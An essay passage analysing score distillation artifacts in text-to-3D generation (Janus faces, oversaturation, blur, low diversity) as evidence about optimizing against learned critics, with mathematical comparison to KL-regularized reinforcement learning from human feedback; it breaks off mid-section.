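# Score distillation artifacts as evidence about optimizing against learned critics

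## How score distillation works and how it resembles reinforcement learning against a reward model

Score distillation makes a 3D object from a text description, using a neural network trained only on flat images. A program starts with a shapeless blob, renders it from random angles, and adjusts it thousands of times until the image network assigns high probability to the renders as pictures of what the text describes. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique because labelled 3D data were scarce, while image generators were already very good. The objects were recognisable and often striking, but they had regular faults, such as animals with a face on every side.

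The faults matter outside computer graphics because they come from an optimizer searching for outputs that do well under a frozen learned critic. A learned critic is a trained network whose output people use to judge or correct what another process produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chat assistants, has much the same arrangement, with text in place of 3D objects. Whether the faults in one are evidence about the other depends on how closely their mechanics match.

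### Diffusion models, the score and guidance

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes an image $x$, picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\sigma_t$ grows from near 0 to near 1 and $\alpha_t$ shrinks, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network takes $z_t$ and $t$ as input and outputs $\epsilon_\phi(z_t; t)$, a prediction of the added noise. Its training loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the actual noise.

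A network that can do this has also learned the direction in which images become more probable. This direction is the score, the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the data, and it equals the negative of the predicted noise divided by $\sigma_t$. Adding noise makes an image less plausible, so a step against the predicted noise makes it more plausible. Ordinarily, a program generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, which is called ancestral sampling.

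Text enters through classifier-free guidance. The same network learns to predict noise both with a caption $y$ and without one, and the program then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \omega\,\epsilon_\phi(z_t; t)$$

The number $\omega$ is the guidance weight. If the network predicts 0.30 at some pixel with the caption and 0.28 without it, the guided prediction is 0.30 when $\omega = 0$ and 2.30 when $\omega = 100$. Of that 2.30, 2.00 is the 0.02 gap between the two predictions multiplied by 100. Raising the weight makes images fit their captions better but vary less. Poole and colleagues put the usual range for image generation at 5 to 30, and used 100 for 3D objects.

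### One update, step by step

DreamFusion stores its object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that returns an opacity and a colour for any point in space. The network has weights $\theta$, and a renderer uses it to produce an image $x = g(\theta)$ from one camera. The critic is the lowest-resolution version of Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. One update of score distillation sampling (SDS), the form of score distillation that DreamFusion introduced, runs as follows.

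1. Choose a camera. The program draws a random direction, height and distance, and places a light. It also appends "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the caption, depending on where the camera landed.
2. Render the object at 64 × 64 pixels. Some renders have colour and some are plain white under a lamp. The white ones discourage the optimizer from painting a picture of a squirrel on a flat sheet, which from the right angle looks the same as a squirrel.
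3. Add noise. The program draws $t$ between 0.02 and 0.98 and forms $z_t$ from the render.
4. Let the frozen diffusion model predict the noise, with guidance weight 100.
5. Subtract the noise that actually went in. What remains is one number for each colour value of each pixel. Where it is positive, the model has counted part of the rendered content as noise, and that value should come down.
6. Push the difference back through the renderer into $\theta$, so that the object itself changes.

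The program repeats this 15,000 times for each object, which took about an hour and a half on Google's specialised hardware. Averaged over noise levels and noise draws, the update is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\,\big(\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. Subtracting $\epsilon$ leaves the average unchanged, since the noise has mean zero. It makes single updates much less erratic.

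The formula deliberately omits the U-Net Jacobian, the derivative of the diffusion network's output with respect to its input (the U-Net is the network's architecture). An obvious way to use a diffusion model as a judge is to minimize its training loss over the image instead of over the network. By the chain rule, the gradient then has three factors: the noise difference, the U-Net Jacobian, and the derivative of the renderer. Poole and colleagues tried this full version first and got unrealistic pictures, even when they optimized pixels directly with no 3D object involved. The Jacobian takes a lot of compute because it requires backpropagating through the whole diffusion model. It is also poorly behaved at low noise, where it approximates a second derivative of a density that the network learned only through its first derivative. So they dropped it and showed that the remaining expression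 is itself the gradient of a weighted KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between noised renders and the diffusion model's noised images.

Without the Jacobian, the network's output is the update. Poole and colleagues write that the model "acts like an efficient, frozen critic that predicts image-space edits". Lin, Gao and colleagues (2022) also describe the diffusion model as a critic in *Magic3D*, a faster successor.

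### Four failures

The best-known fault is the Janus problem, named after the two-faced Roman god, in which an object repeats a face or another front-view feature on several of its sides. In one of DreamFusion's tests, a bulldog in a pirate hat came out flat and with multiple faces when the researchers left words describing the view out of the caption. *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) connects the fault with a bias in image models, which produce the front of a cat more readily than its back. Each render of a Janus object looks acceptable by itself, and the fault shows only when someone compares views from different sides.

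Oversaturated images have garishly intense colours. Poole and colleagues also saw oversaturation in 2D images whenever they used SDS instead of ancestral sampling, so cameras and geometry can't be the only cause. A known remedy that limits extreme pixel values during sampling reduced the problem somewhat in 2D images but did not eliminate it in 3D objects.

Oversmoothing is the waxy look of surfaces without fine texture. Accounts of its cause differ. Poole and colleagues attribute it to small guidance weights, which they say is probably why they needed a weight of 100. *Rethinking Score Distillation as a Bridge Between Image Distributions* (2024) attributes both the smoothing and the garish colour to the exaggerated caption term, which dominates the update at weights that high. Some detail is also missing because a critic that takes 64 × 64 pixel images as input cannot supply anything finer.

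Low diversity means that runs with different random seeds produce nearly the same object. Poole and colleagues varied the seed and the guidance weight together for two captions, a robot couple dining and a chimpanzee dressed as Henry VIII, and saw little variation between seeds. They suspected both the objective and the high noise levels, at which the smoothed density may have few separate peaks.

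*Efficient 3D Content Reconstruction and Generation* (Li, 2026) still lists oversaturated colours, Janus faces and limited diversity as characteristic of score distillation, and says each object takes one to ten hours. Li's own system uses a diffusion model to generate four consistent views and a second network to convert them directly into an object, which takes 5 to 20 seconds in total. Score distillation is therefore no longer the quick way to get a 3D model from text, but it has left a large published record of many small variations on one optimizer and one critic.

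### Reward models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with people choosing between pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model is a network trained on such choices to give any answer a number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard form. Write $s$ for the prompt, $a$ for an answer and $r(s,a)$ for the reward. The model assumes that people prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ with probability

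$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2))}}$$

and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Only differences count. Adding 5 to every reward changes nothing, so the number has no natural zero.

A language model then produces answers, the reward model grades them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-graded answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

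$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,r(s,a)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training (the "policy"), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own answers. It is large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give.

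Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what this penalty does. Take it away, and the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward. This would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration, because the bare objective charges the policy for every answer that is less than the best. With the penalty, the optimum is a full distribution:

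$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Developers differ in how strictly they keep the penalty. Lambert calls it the most popular form of regularization as of 2026. *ARMOR* (2026) calls it the standard defence against overoptimization, but also describes DAPO, a widely used algorithm that removes it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so the total drift from the original model has no fixed limit.

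The reward model outputs a proxy score, which stands in for what people want. To check it, researchers set aside a more trusted measure, the gold score. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the gold score falls. The measured curves for it come from research on reinforcement learning.

In one small 3D case, though, a proxy score did diverge from a better check. Dream Fields, a predecessor of DreamFusion, optimizes objects against CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. In the conference version of *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2023) rebuilt that method and measured how often CLIP could pick the right caption for a render from among 153. On colour renders, accuracy was 99.9% with the CLIP network that had guided the optimization and a still high 82.9% with a different one. On plain white renders, which show only the shape,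 it was about 1%, close to chance. With the different CLIP network, DreamFusion scored 58.5% on shape and 79.7% in colour.

Scoring with a second critic of the same family gave a lower number but did not reveal the failure, while a different kind of picture showed it immediately. DreamFusion's own stripped-down version follows the same pattern. It scored higher than the full method on coloured renders, 88.4% to 79.7%, even though it is the version that produced the many-headed dog.

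### How far the likeness goes

Guidance brings the two procedures closer than they look. By Bayes' rule, a program that follows the guided prediction at a given noise level is climbing

$$\log p(z_t) + (1+\omega)\,\log p(y \mid z_t)$$

which is the log probability of the picture plus a heavily weighted log probability that the caption fits it. The logarithm of the KL-regularized optimum is $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$, plus a constant. The forms match. The caption-free image model occupies the place of the reference model, the fit to the caption occupies the place of the reward, and $1+\omega$ occupies the place of $1/\beta$. A guidance weight of 100 therefore corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.01. That figure means little in absolute terms, because rewards come in arbitrary units, but a multiplier of 101 on the caption's side leaves the image prior with a weak hold.

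*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that pulling a student language model towards a teacher is the same as reinforcement learning with the teacher's log probability as the reward, plus a bonus for entropy, which rewards spreading probability over many outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches a similar equivalence for a variant with an explicit KL penalty. SDS also pulls renders towards a teacher, but one object gives only one picture per camera, so the entropy is constant, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the bonus has no effect. This makes SDS mode-seeking, which means it concentrates on the most probable outputs and ignores the rest.

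The table sets DreamFusion's procedure beside the standard recipe for language models that Lambert describes.

| | Score distillation sampling | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer changes | The parameters of one 3D object, from a random start | The weights of a language model, from a capable starting model |
| What the critic returns | A direction of change for every pixel, and no overall grade | One number per answer, and usually no direction |
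| What the critic sees | One noisy view at a time | The whole answer |
| What holds the result back | The caption-free image model, as a small part of the target | Usually a KL penalty towards the starting model |
| What comes out | A single object per run | A distribution over answers for every prompt |
| Retraining of the critic | None; a later variant trains a second model alongside the frozen one | None within a run; developers can retrain between rounds |

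Several of these differences could break the analogy, and they don't all threaten the same part of it.

The most serious difference is that SDS optimizes a single object. A language model can give a range of answers, and one can watch that range shrink during training. An SDS run has only one object throughout, so "low diversity" refers to a comparison between separate runs. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the objective with no KL penalty, whose optimum is also a single point. Conclusions about diversity should therefore apply best to training with a weak penalty or none.

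SDS usually gets a more detailed signal from its critic than reinforcement learning gets from a reward model. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, and the critic returns a correction for each of them at every step. A reward model returns one number, which a policy-gradient algorithm can use only by comparing many sampled answers. Some methods for image and video models do pass the reward's gradient directly into the generator, though *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires a differentiable reward model. SDS omits the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, which people use to construct adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a network. Korbak and colleagues warn that reward models are vulnerable to such examples and that language models can exploit them. Without that derivative, SDS may be a gentler test of a critic than one might expect from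 its more detailed signal, which might otherwise find weak spots sooner.

The diffusion model returns no grade, so SDS has no proxy score to plot. Overoptimization is defined by comparing two curves, and the proxy score is one of them. SDS also has no starting model from which to measure the distance travelled. The comparison with reinforcement learning therefore has to rest on finished objects and on how they change when someone adjusts a setting such as the guidance weight.

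Repeated faces may depend on the critic scoring only one side of the object at a time. If so, the analogy holds only where a reward model scores part of the work, such as a single step of a long task, because a reward model normally scores the entire answer.

The two kinds of critic also learn from different data. Image generators train on billions of captioned pictures. The reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used about 33,000 prompts according to Lambert, and in two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. If a fault appears in SDS despite the diffusion model's much larger dataset, more preference data may not remove the corresponding fault in reinforcement learning. Finding no fault in the diffusion model, however, would be weak evidence that reward models have none.

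### Three candidate causes, and why the variants help

A bad result from optimizing against a learned critic can have three sources. The critic may assign high probability to improbable or unwanted things, because its training data were unbalanced or because the optimizer has reached inputs unlike its training data. The objective may be wrong, in which case even a perfect critic would give the same bad result, as with Korbak and colleagues' policy that collapses under a flawless reward. Or the optimizer may fail to find solutions that score better on the objective. Poole and colleagues report such cases, in which the search gets stuck with the whole scene painted on one flat surface. Lin and colleagues describe another, in which the optimization could "cheat" by drawing the object into the background. To prevent this, they made the background network tiny and slowed its learning.

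The guidance weight counts here as part of the objective, since changing it leaves the diffusion model's own weights alone.

Existing classifications of error don't separate faults in the critic, the objective and the optimizer. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a wrong target from a failure to approximate the target, which groups the critic with the objective. Lambert lists optimization error and two faults of the reward model, approximation error and estimation error, but has no separate entry for the objective. The three-way split is more useful for judging remedies. Better training data should help with a faulty critic but not with a faulty objective. A longer or better search should help with a weak optimizer, but it could make either of the other two problems worse.

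We can rarely tell from a finished object whether an artifact comes from the critic or the objective. Janus faces, such as those on a three-faced dog, could come from a critic biased towards front views, but Wang and colleagues argue that they come from an objective that maximizes the probability of each view separately.

Lin and colleagues describe the scene model and the diffusion model as interchangeable modules. Researchers have swapped them, usually to make better-looking objects, and the resulting papers provide a natural experiment on what causes the faults. *RewardSDS* (2025) keeps the diffusion model but uses a reward model to weight the noise samples. Variational score distillation (VSD) also keeps the frozen critic, but it trains a second diffusion model on the object's own renders and subtracts that model's score where SDS subtracts the raw noise. The method of Wang and colleagues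 differs from VSD in whether that second model receives the camera position. Other researchers replaced the critic itself with a multi-view diffusion model, which evaluates several views of one object together with their camera positions. If a fault disappears when only the critic changes, the critic contributed to it. If the fault persists with a new critic but disappears under a new objective, the objective is the more likely cause.

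This is an unplanned experiment, with the weaknesses one would expect. Researchers publish the variants that worked and choose which captions to show. Some also change several parts at once. Magic3D introduced a new critic, then a second critic at higher resolution, along with a new way of storing the object. 61.7% of raters preferred its results to DreamFusion's, but the improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes. The informative comparisons are between two methods that share a critic, a scene representation and a set of captions, and differ in a single term.

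## What the score distillation objective rewards, by mathematical analysis

Mathematical analysis can partly separate the flaws caused by the critic from those caused by the objective, without experiments. If the diffusion model had learned the distribution of captioned photographs perfectly, any remaining flaws in the object that best satisfies SDS would have to come from the objective.

### Each view gets its own likelihood

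Poole and colleagues showed that SDS descends a weighted KL divergence between noised renders and the diffusion model's noised images. Write $c$ for the camera, $q_t(z_t \mid c)$ for the distribution of noised renders from that camera, and $p_t(z_t \mid y)$ for the model's noised images with caption $y$. With a positive weight $\Omega(t)$ for each noise level, the objective to minimize is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,c}\Big[\Omega(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_t(z_t \mid c)\,\|\,p_t(z_t \mid y)\big)\Big]$$

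This is a reverse KL divergence because the average is over the renders, not the model's images. The loss rises when the model assigns low probability to a render, but not when the renders leave out a kind of image to which the model assigns high probability.

Wang and colleagues split the divergence into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim q_t}\big[\log p_t(z_t \mid y)\big] \;-\; H\big[q_t(z_t \mid c)\big]$$

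Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Normally the entropy pulls against the likelihood, since a distribution that huddles on the highest peak of $p_t$ has little of it. But a single object gives exactly one image per camera. The only randomness left in $z_t$ is the noise that the program added, so $q_t$ is a Gaussian around the render, and with $D$ colour values its entropy is

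$$H = \tfrac{D}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\big)$$

The object's parameters $\theta$ don't appear in this formula, so the entropy is constant in $\theta$ and contributes no gradient. For a 64 × 64 colour image at $\sigma_t = 0.5$, it is about 8,900 nats whether the render shows a well-formed dog, a dog with six faces or a grey wall. The remaining term rewards making the render from each camera as probable as possible, one camera at a time. The views affect each other only because they share one set of parameters.

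The same missing term explains why separate runs resemble each other. Ramanan and Rajagopalan (2026), in *Probability-Flow Distillation*, treat many runs as a population of points and follow its spread. They leave out the 3D renderer, so that each point is simply an image. If the target is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\rho$, and $\tau$ measures how long the optimization has run, the population's standard deviation shrinks as

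$$\nu_\tau = \nu_0\, e^{-A(\rho)\,\tau}, \qquad A(\rho) = 1 - \rho \arctan(1/\rho) > 0$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ the rate is about 0.45, so roughly 1% of the original spread remains after ten units of time. Even a population that starts with the right spread loses it, because each point's update doesn't depend on where the other points are.

When there are several peaks, each point climbs the one whose slope it started on, so runs still vary somewhat. DreamFusion's chimpanzees, however, were nearly identical across seeds. The objective explains why each run ends on a peak, but for all seeds to end on the same one, there must be few peaks, as Poole and colleagues suspected.

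### A dog in front of three cameras

Take three cameras, one in front of a dog, one beside it and one behind. Suppose that 60% of photographs with the caption "a dog" show the front, 25% the side and 15% the back, and that the critic's probabilities match these figures exactly. For simplicity, treat each view as a single picture. The average log probability of a three-faced dog is $\log 0.60 = -0.51$. For a correct dog it is

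$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\log 0.60 + \log 0.25 + \log 0.15\big) = -1.26$$

The three-faced dog scores best because people mostly photograph dogs from the front, and the critic reflects this correctly. But SDS scores each picture separately on how probable it is as a photograph of a dog, when it should score how probable the three pictures are together as photographs of the same dog.

The result also depends on the photographers' habit. If all three views were equally common, every combination would score $\log(1/3) = -1.10$, and the objective would not favor a correct dog over a three-faced one. Any slight bias would then decide between them. If the critic takes the camera's position into account, likelihood alone is enough to favor the correct dog. Suppose the critic gives 90% to the right view for each camera and 5% to each wrong one. The correct dog now scores −0.11 and the three-faced dog −2.03,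 with the objective unchanged. DreamFusion attempts this by adding "back view" to the caption, which works only as well as the image model responds to those words.

So I would not file the Janus problem under "objective" alone, as the derivation invites one to do.

 The objective fails to discourage repetition, and a critic that ignores the camera's position supplies the reason to repeat.

The example also compares finished objects, whereas SDS optimizes an object from a random start. Wang and colleagues assume that the image distribution usually has a single peak, at the most familiar view. If back views form a separate peak, an object that happens to develop a proper back early can keep it. The arithmetic shows that the three-faced dog scores higher, but it doesn't prove that every run must produce one.

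Wang and colleagues propose to put the entropy back, but to measure it over the views from all cameras pooled together. That quantity does depend on the object. At low noise, three different views have $\log 3 = 1.10$ more pooled entropy than three identical ones. (At high noise the views blur into one another and the gap closes.) Give this entropy a weight $\lambda$ and add it to the average log probability:

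| What the three cameras see | Average log probability | Entropy across views | Has the highest total when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, front, front | −0.51 | 0 | $\lambda$ is below 0.46 |
| Front, front, side | −0.80 | 0.64 | $\lambda$ is between 0.46 and 1 |
| Front, side, back | −1.26 | 1.10 | $\lambda$ is above 1 |

The correct dog ranks above the three-faced one once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75/1.10, or about 0.7. But at that point a dog with two fronts and a side ranks above both, and it stays there until $\lambda$ reaches 1. A moderate bonus can therefore produce a dog with two faces instead of three. Wang and colleagues built an algorithm on this term and got their best results with a weight of around 0.5. The thresholds in the table depend on the invented percentages, so they don't transfer to those experiments.

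Wang and colleagues prove that at $\lambda = 1$ the objective becomes the KL divergence between the pooled views and the model's images, so minimizing it pushes the views to match the whole distribution of photographs. With many cameras instead of three, the best object would show its front to 60% of them, its side to 25% and its back to 15%. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the shares would be 81%, 14% and 5%. A real dog in this example shows each view to a third of the cameras. No finite $\lambda$ produces exactly that split, because the entropy term discourages repetition but doesn't remove the photographers' bias toward the front.

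### Why the most probable picture is untypical

Maximizing likelihood causes problems even with one camera. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you toss it 12,288 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Typical sequences contain about 7,373 heads. Each is far less probable than all heads, but there are so many that together they account for nearly all the probability.

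Images behave similarly. If each of the 12,288 values in a 64 × 64 colour image varied independently as a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the density would be highest at the centre, where every value equals its average. The distance of a random sample from that centre is close to

$$\sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 111$$

and nearly every sample falls within 3 of that figure. The density at the centre is higher than at a typical sample by a factor of about $e^{6144}$, but the region around the centre is so small that samples never land there. An optimizer that maximizes density goes straight to it and returns the average picture, without any of the variation that real pictures have.

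Poole and colleagues noted that the modes of high-dimensional generative models are often far from typical samples, and hoped that training at many noise levels would help avoid this problem.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the high-density images of real diffusion models. Their program generates an image normally down to a chosen noise level, then follows the rest of the denoising path without adding fresh noise. This produces the most probable clean image given the noisy one when the data are Gaussian. It is only an approximation for real images, but it still finds much higher densities. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, none of the 512 ordinary samples they generated at each noise level had a higher density than the program's output.

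The high-density images were unrealistic. Switching at a high noise level produced blank images, switching at a moderate level produced cartoon-like drawings, and switching at a low level produced blurry pictures. The training sets contained no cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces by varying amounts, producing 1,344 images, and found that blurring always raised the density and that stronger blurring raised it more. Across these images, the estimated density had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size.

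The Gaussian example shows that a critic can give a blurred face a high density without being faulty, because even a perfect model gives its highest density to a bland image. A higher density therefore doesn't mean a better picture. Karczewski and colleagues could not compare their models with the true density of photographs, so some of the effect, perhaps the cartoons especially, may still be network error.

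It is less certain how much of this carries over to SDS, because SDS averages over noise levels instead of switching at a single level, and it uses a caption with a very high guidance weight, while these experiments measured the density of unguided models. The results fit the waxy surfaces and missing texture but don't explain the garish colour, for which guidance seems a more likely cause.

### Guidance as a tilted distribution

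Written as a density instead of a logarithm, the target of guidance at each noise level is

$$\tilde p_t(z_t \mid y) \;\propto\; p_t(z_t)\; p_t(y \mid z_t)^{\,1+\omega}$$

The guided distribution is the caption-free distribution of images, reweighted by a power of the probability that the caption fits. Suppose one picture is nine times as common as another, but the caption fits the common one with probability 0.5 and the rare one with probability 0.6. Without extra guidance, the common picture gets 88% of their combined probability. At a guidance weight of about 11, the two are equally likely. At DreamFusion's weight of 100, the rare picture is about ten million times as likely as the common one.

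The classifier $p_t(y \mid z_t)$ in this formula is not trained separately but is implicit in the ratio of two densities, one with the caption and one without. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) points out that this ratio gives a true class probability only if the two densities are consistent under Bayes' rule. A true probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the reward an optimizer can get from better caption fit. Separate errors in the two predictions can break the consistency and remove that limit, so the ratio can become very large wherever the caption-free model gives too low a density.

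Even a consistent pair can send SDS far from the data. Suppose images in general have an average redness of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and images with the caption "a fox" have an average of 0.1 with the same standard deviation. Setting the guided update to zero gives a redness of

$$(1+\omega)\times 0.1 = 10.1$$

for a weight of 100. That is ten standard deviations from anything typical, with or without the caption. Both densities are exact here, so the overshoot comes entirely from the objective.

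### Where guidance departs from the reinforcement learning optimum

The optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the same form, with $\log p(y \mid x)$ as the reward and $1+\omega$ in place of $1/\beta$. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) compares the two, and *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) proves that a suitably tilted policy has at least as much expected reward as its reference. The proof assumes that the tilting factor increases with the reward, which may not be true of a learned critic far from its training data.

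The likeness also matters to people who train image models with reinforcement learning, because using a guided reference model in the KL penalty changes the objective, even if they choose it only for convenience. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) shows that replacing a plain reference model with a guided one is equivalent to adding a second reward, proportional to the log ratio of the guided to the plain model.

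The match breaks down once noise enters. Reinforcement learning rewards finished outputs, so its optimum tilts the distribution of clean images. Guidance tilts the distribution at every noise level separately. Write $w$ for the power, $1+\omega$. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) works out the factor that multiplies $p_t(z_t)$ in each case:

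$$\text{clean tilt: } \;\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid x)^{w} \,\big|\, z_t\big] \qquad\quad \text{guidance: } \;\big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid x) \,\big|\, z_t\big]\big)^{w}$$

The averages run over the clean images $x$ that could have produced the noisy one. Suppose one noisy image is equally likely to become a picture that fits the caption with probability 0.9 or one that fits with probability 0.1, while another is certain to become a picture that fits with probability 0.5. For $w = 10$, guidance gives both noisy images the same factor, about 0.001. The clean tilt gives the first image about 0.17, almost 180 times as much, because it has an even chance of becoming the picture that fits with probability 0.9.

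In SDS, the best image therefore depends on the noise level. If the caption in the fox example also halves the variance of redness, then at a weight of 100 the guided peak for clean images is at a redness of about 0.2. At a noise level where the picture makes up a tenth of the variance, the peak corresponds to a redness of about 1.7. With a clean tilt, it would stay at 0.2 at every noise level. SDS averages its updates over all these levels, so its target is a compromise between inconsistent distributions.

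Ordinary guided sampling also fails to produce the clean tilt. *What does guidance do?* (2024) reports that earlier researchers argued this informally and that Bradley and Nakkiran then proved it for a simple Gaussian case. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar problem in control, where a learned critic steers a policy that produces actions by removing noise. The policy failed to reach the optimal action when the critic's gradient was taken at noisy actions, but succeeded with two other ways of computing the gradient. Guidance is still a reasonable local approximation, since *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) derives classifier guidance from the regularized optimum by assuming small denoising steps.

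*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates exactly what guided sampling produces in one solvable case. Images with the caption form several Gaussian clusters, all equally far from the centre of a single Gaussian that represents images without the caption. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by $1+\omega$, so clusters at −3 and 3 move towards −30 and 30 when $1+\omega = 10$. It also concentrates the samples around one point, the image that the sampler would produce from zero initial noise. In this model, guidance therefore both exaggerates features and reduces variety. The paper proves that the concentration has a limit, and reports only a limited degree of it in large image models.

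An SDS run has no such limit, because it produces a point and not a distribution. Writing out the KL penalty shows which part of reinforcement learning it lacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}] \;+\; \beta H(\pi)$$

The middle term keeps answers plausible, and the entropy term keeps them varied. SDS retains a counterpart of the middle term but drops the entropy term. With no reward, a regularized policy over the three dog pictures would return 60% fronts, 25% sides and 15% backs, while SDS would return the front every time. Maximizing an unpenalized reward also yields a single point, but it may be a different point, because SDS still favors plausible outputs.

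*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes a related correction to reinforcement learning from human feedback. It assumes that people's choices reflect an ideal language model $\pi^*$, so the reward is $\gamma \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$ for some constant $\gamma$. Maximizing this reward alone yields only the ideal model's most probable answer. A KL penalty restores some variety but also holds the policy near the starting model. Adding an entropy bonus of weight $\gamma$ makes $\pi^*$ the optimum, which is the same correction as setting $\lambda = 1$ in the example of the dog views.

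In a small simulation, the standard method's error levelled off as preference data grew, while the corrected method's error kept falling. On a summarization task, the gain was slight, about as large as the differences between random seeds. GPT-4 preferred the corrected model's summaries to human-written ones 73% of the time, against 72% for the standard method. With a larger model, the figures were 84% and 82%. Both methods kept their KL penalty in the summarization experiment, so it doesn't show how much the entropy bonus would help without one.

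### The same objective can give different objects

All of this analysis concerns which object scores best. It cannot say which object a run will actually produce, and variational score distillation shows how large that gap can be. For a single object, Wang and colleagues prove that the noise subtracted in SDS and the score subtracted in VSD both contribute zero on average, which leaves the two methods with the same expected update and the same objective. (The proof fails when several objects share the second diffusion model, since the subtracted term can then push them apart.)

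Yet the objects looked different when Ramanan and Rajagopalan ran both methods on 22 captions. They describe the SDS surfaces as oversaturated and washed out, while VSD recovered fine geometry and texture. On ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences between images, SDS scored −1.15 and VSD scored 0.68.

Some of that difference may come from the settings. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, SDS used its usual guidance weight of 100 and VSD used 7.5. Since the weight changes the tilted distribution, the two runs had different targets even though the formulas agree. The proof also assumes that VSD's second model gives the exact score of the current renders. In practice, that model starts as a copy of the image model and must be continually trained as the object changes, so its errors need not average to zero. Two methods with equal average updates can also differ in how much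 their individual steps vary, which may lead them to different peaks.

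## Experiments on flat images, and where oversaturation and blur come from

Researchers can test score distillation without a 3D object by optimizing the pixels of a single image directly, which rules out the camera, lighting and surface as causes of any fault. Ordinary sampling from the same frozen diffusion model, with the same caption, provides a control. If sampling gives a sharp image with natural colours and SDS gives a blurred or oversaturated one, the model had learned enough to make a good image, so the fault lies in the SDS procedure.

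In *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM*, Lukoianov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image model, with a guidance weight of 7.5. The ordinary sampler produced a photorealistic picture and SDS produced a blurry one.

### Why the guidance weight went up to 100

DreamFusion avoided the blur with a guidance weight of 100. Poole and colleagues support this choice with a grid of finished 3D objects made with different weights and seeds, without scores. Quality improved as the weight rose, and they saw no severe artifacts even above 100. They suggest that 3D objects tolerate high weights because the NeRF passes its colours through a function that keeps them between 0 and 1, whereas an image sampler can exceed that range and needs clipping.

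On flat images the price of a high weight is easier to see. *Adversarial Score Distillation* (2023) shows SDS pictures of an astronaut on a horse and of a villa, which are too smooth at a weight of 7.5 and oversaturated at 100. Katzir, Patashnik and colleagues (2023), in *Noise-free Score Distillation*, got much the same result with matched seeds. At 100 the main object was clear, but the background lacked detail and a dog had purple eyes. (Users of Stable Diffusion usually quote $1+\omega$ instead of $\omega$, so their 7.5 is 6.5 in the formula for guidance given earlier. The difference is negligible here.)

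Both Katzir's and Lukoianov's teams show that standard samplers also produce oversaturated images when the guidance weight is large. SDS differs in that it blurs at the weights where those samplers work well, which forces people to use weights where nearly everything oversaturates. An explanation of the blur would therefore account for much of the oversaturation as well.

The SDS update has two parts:

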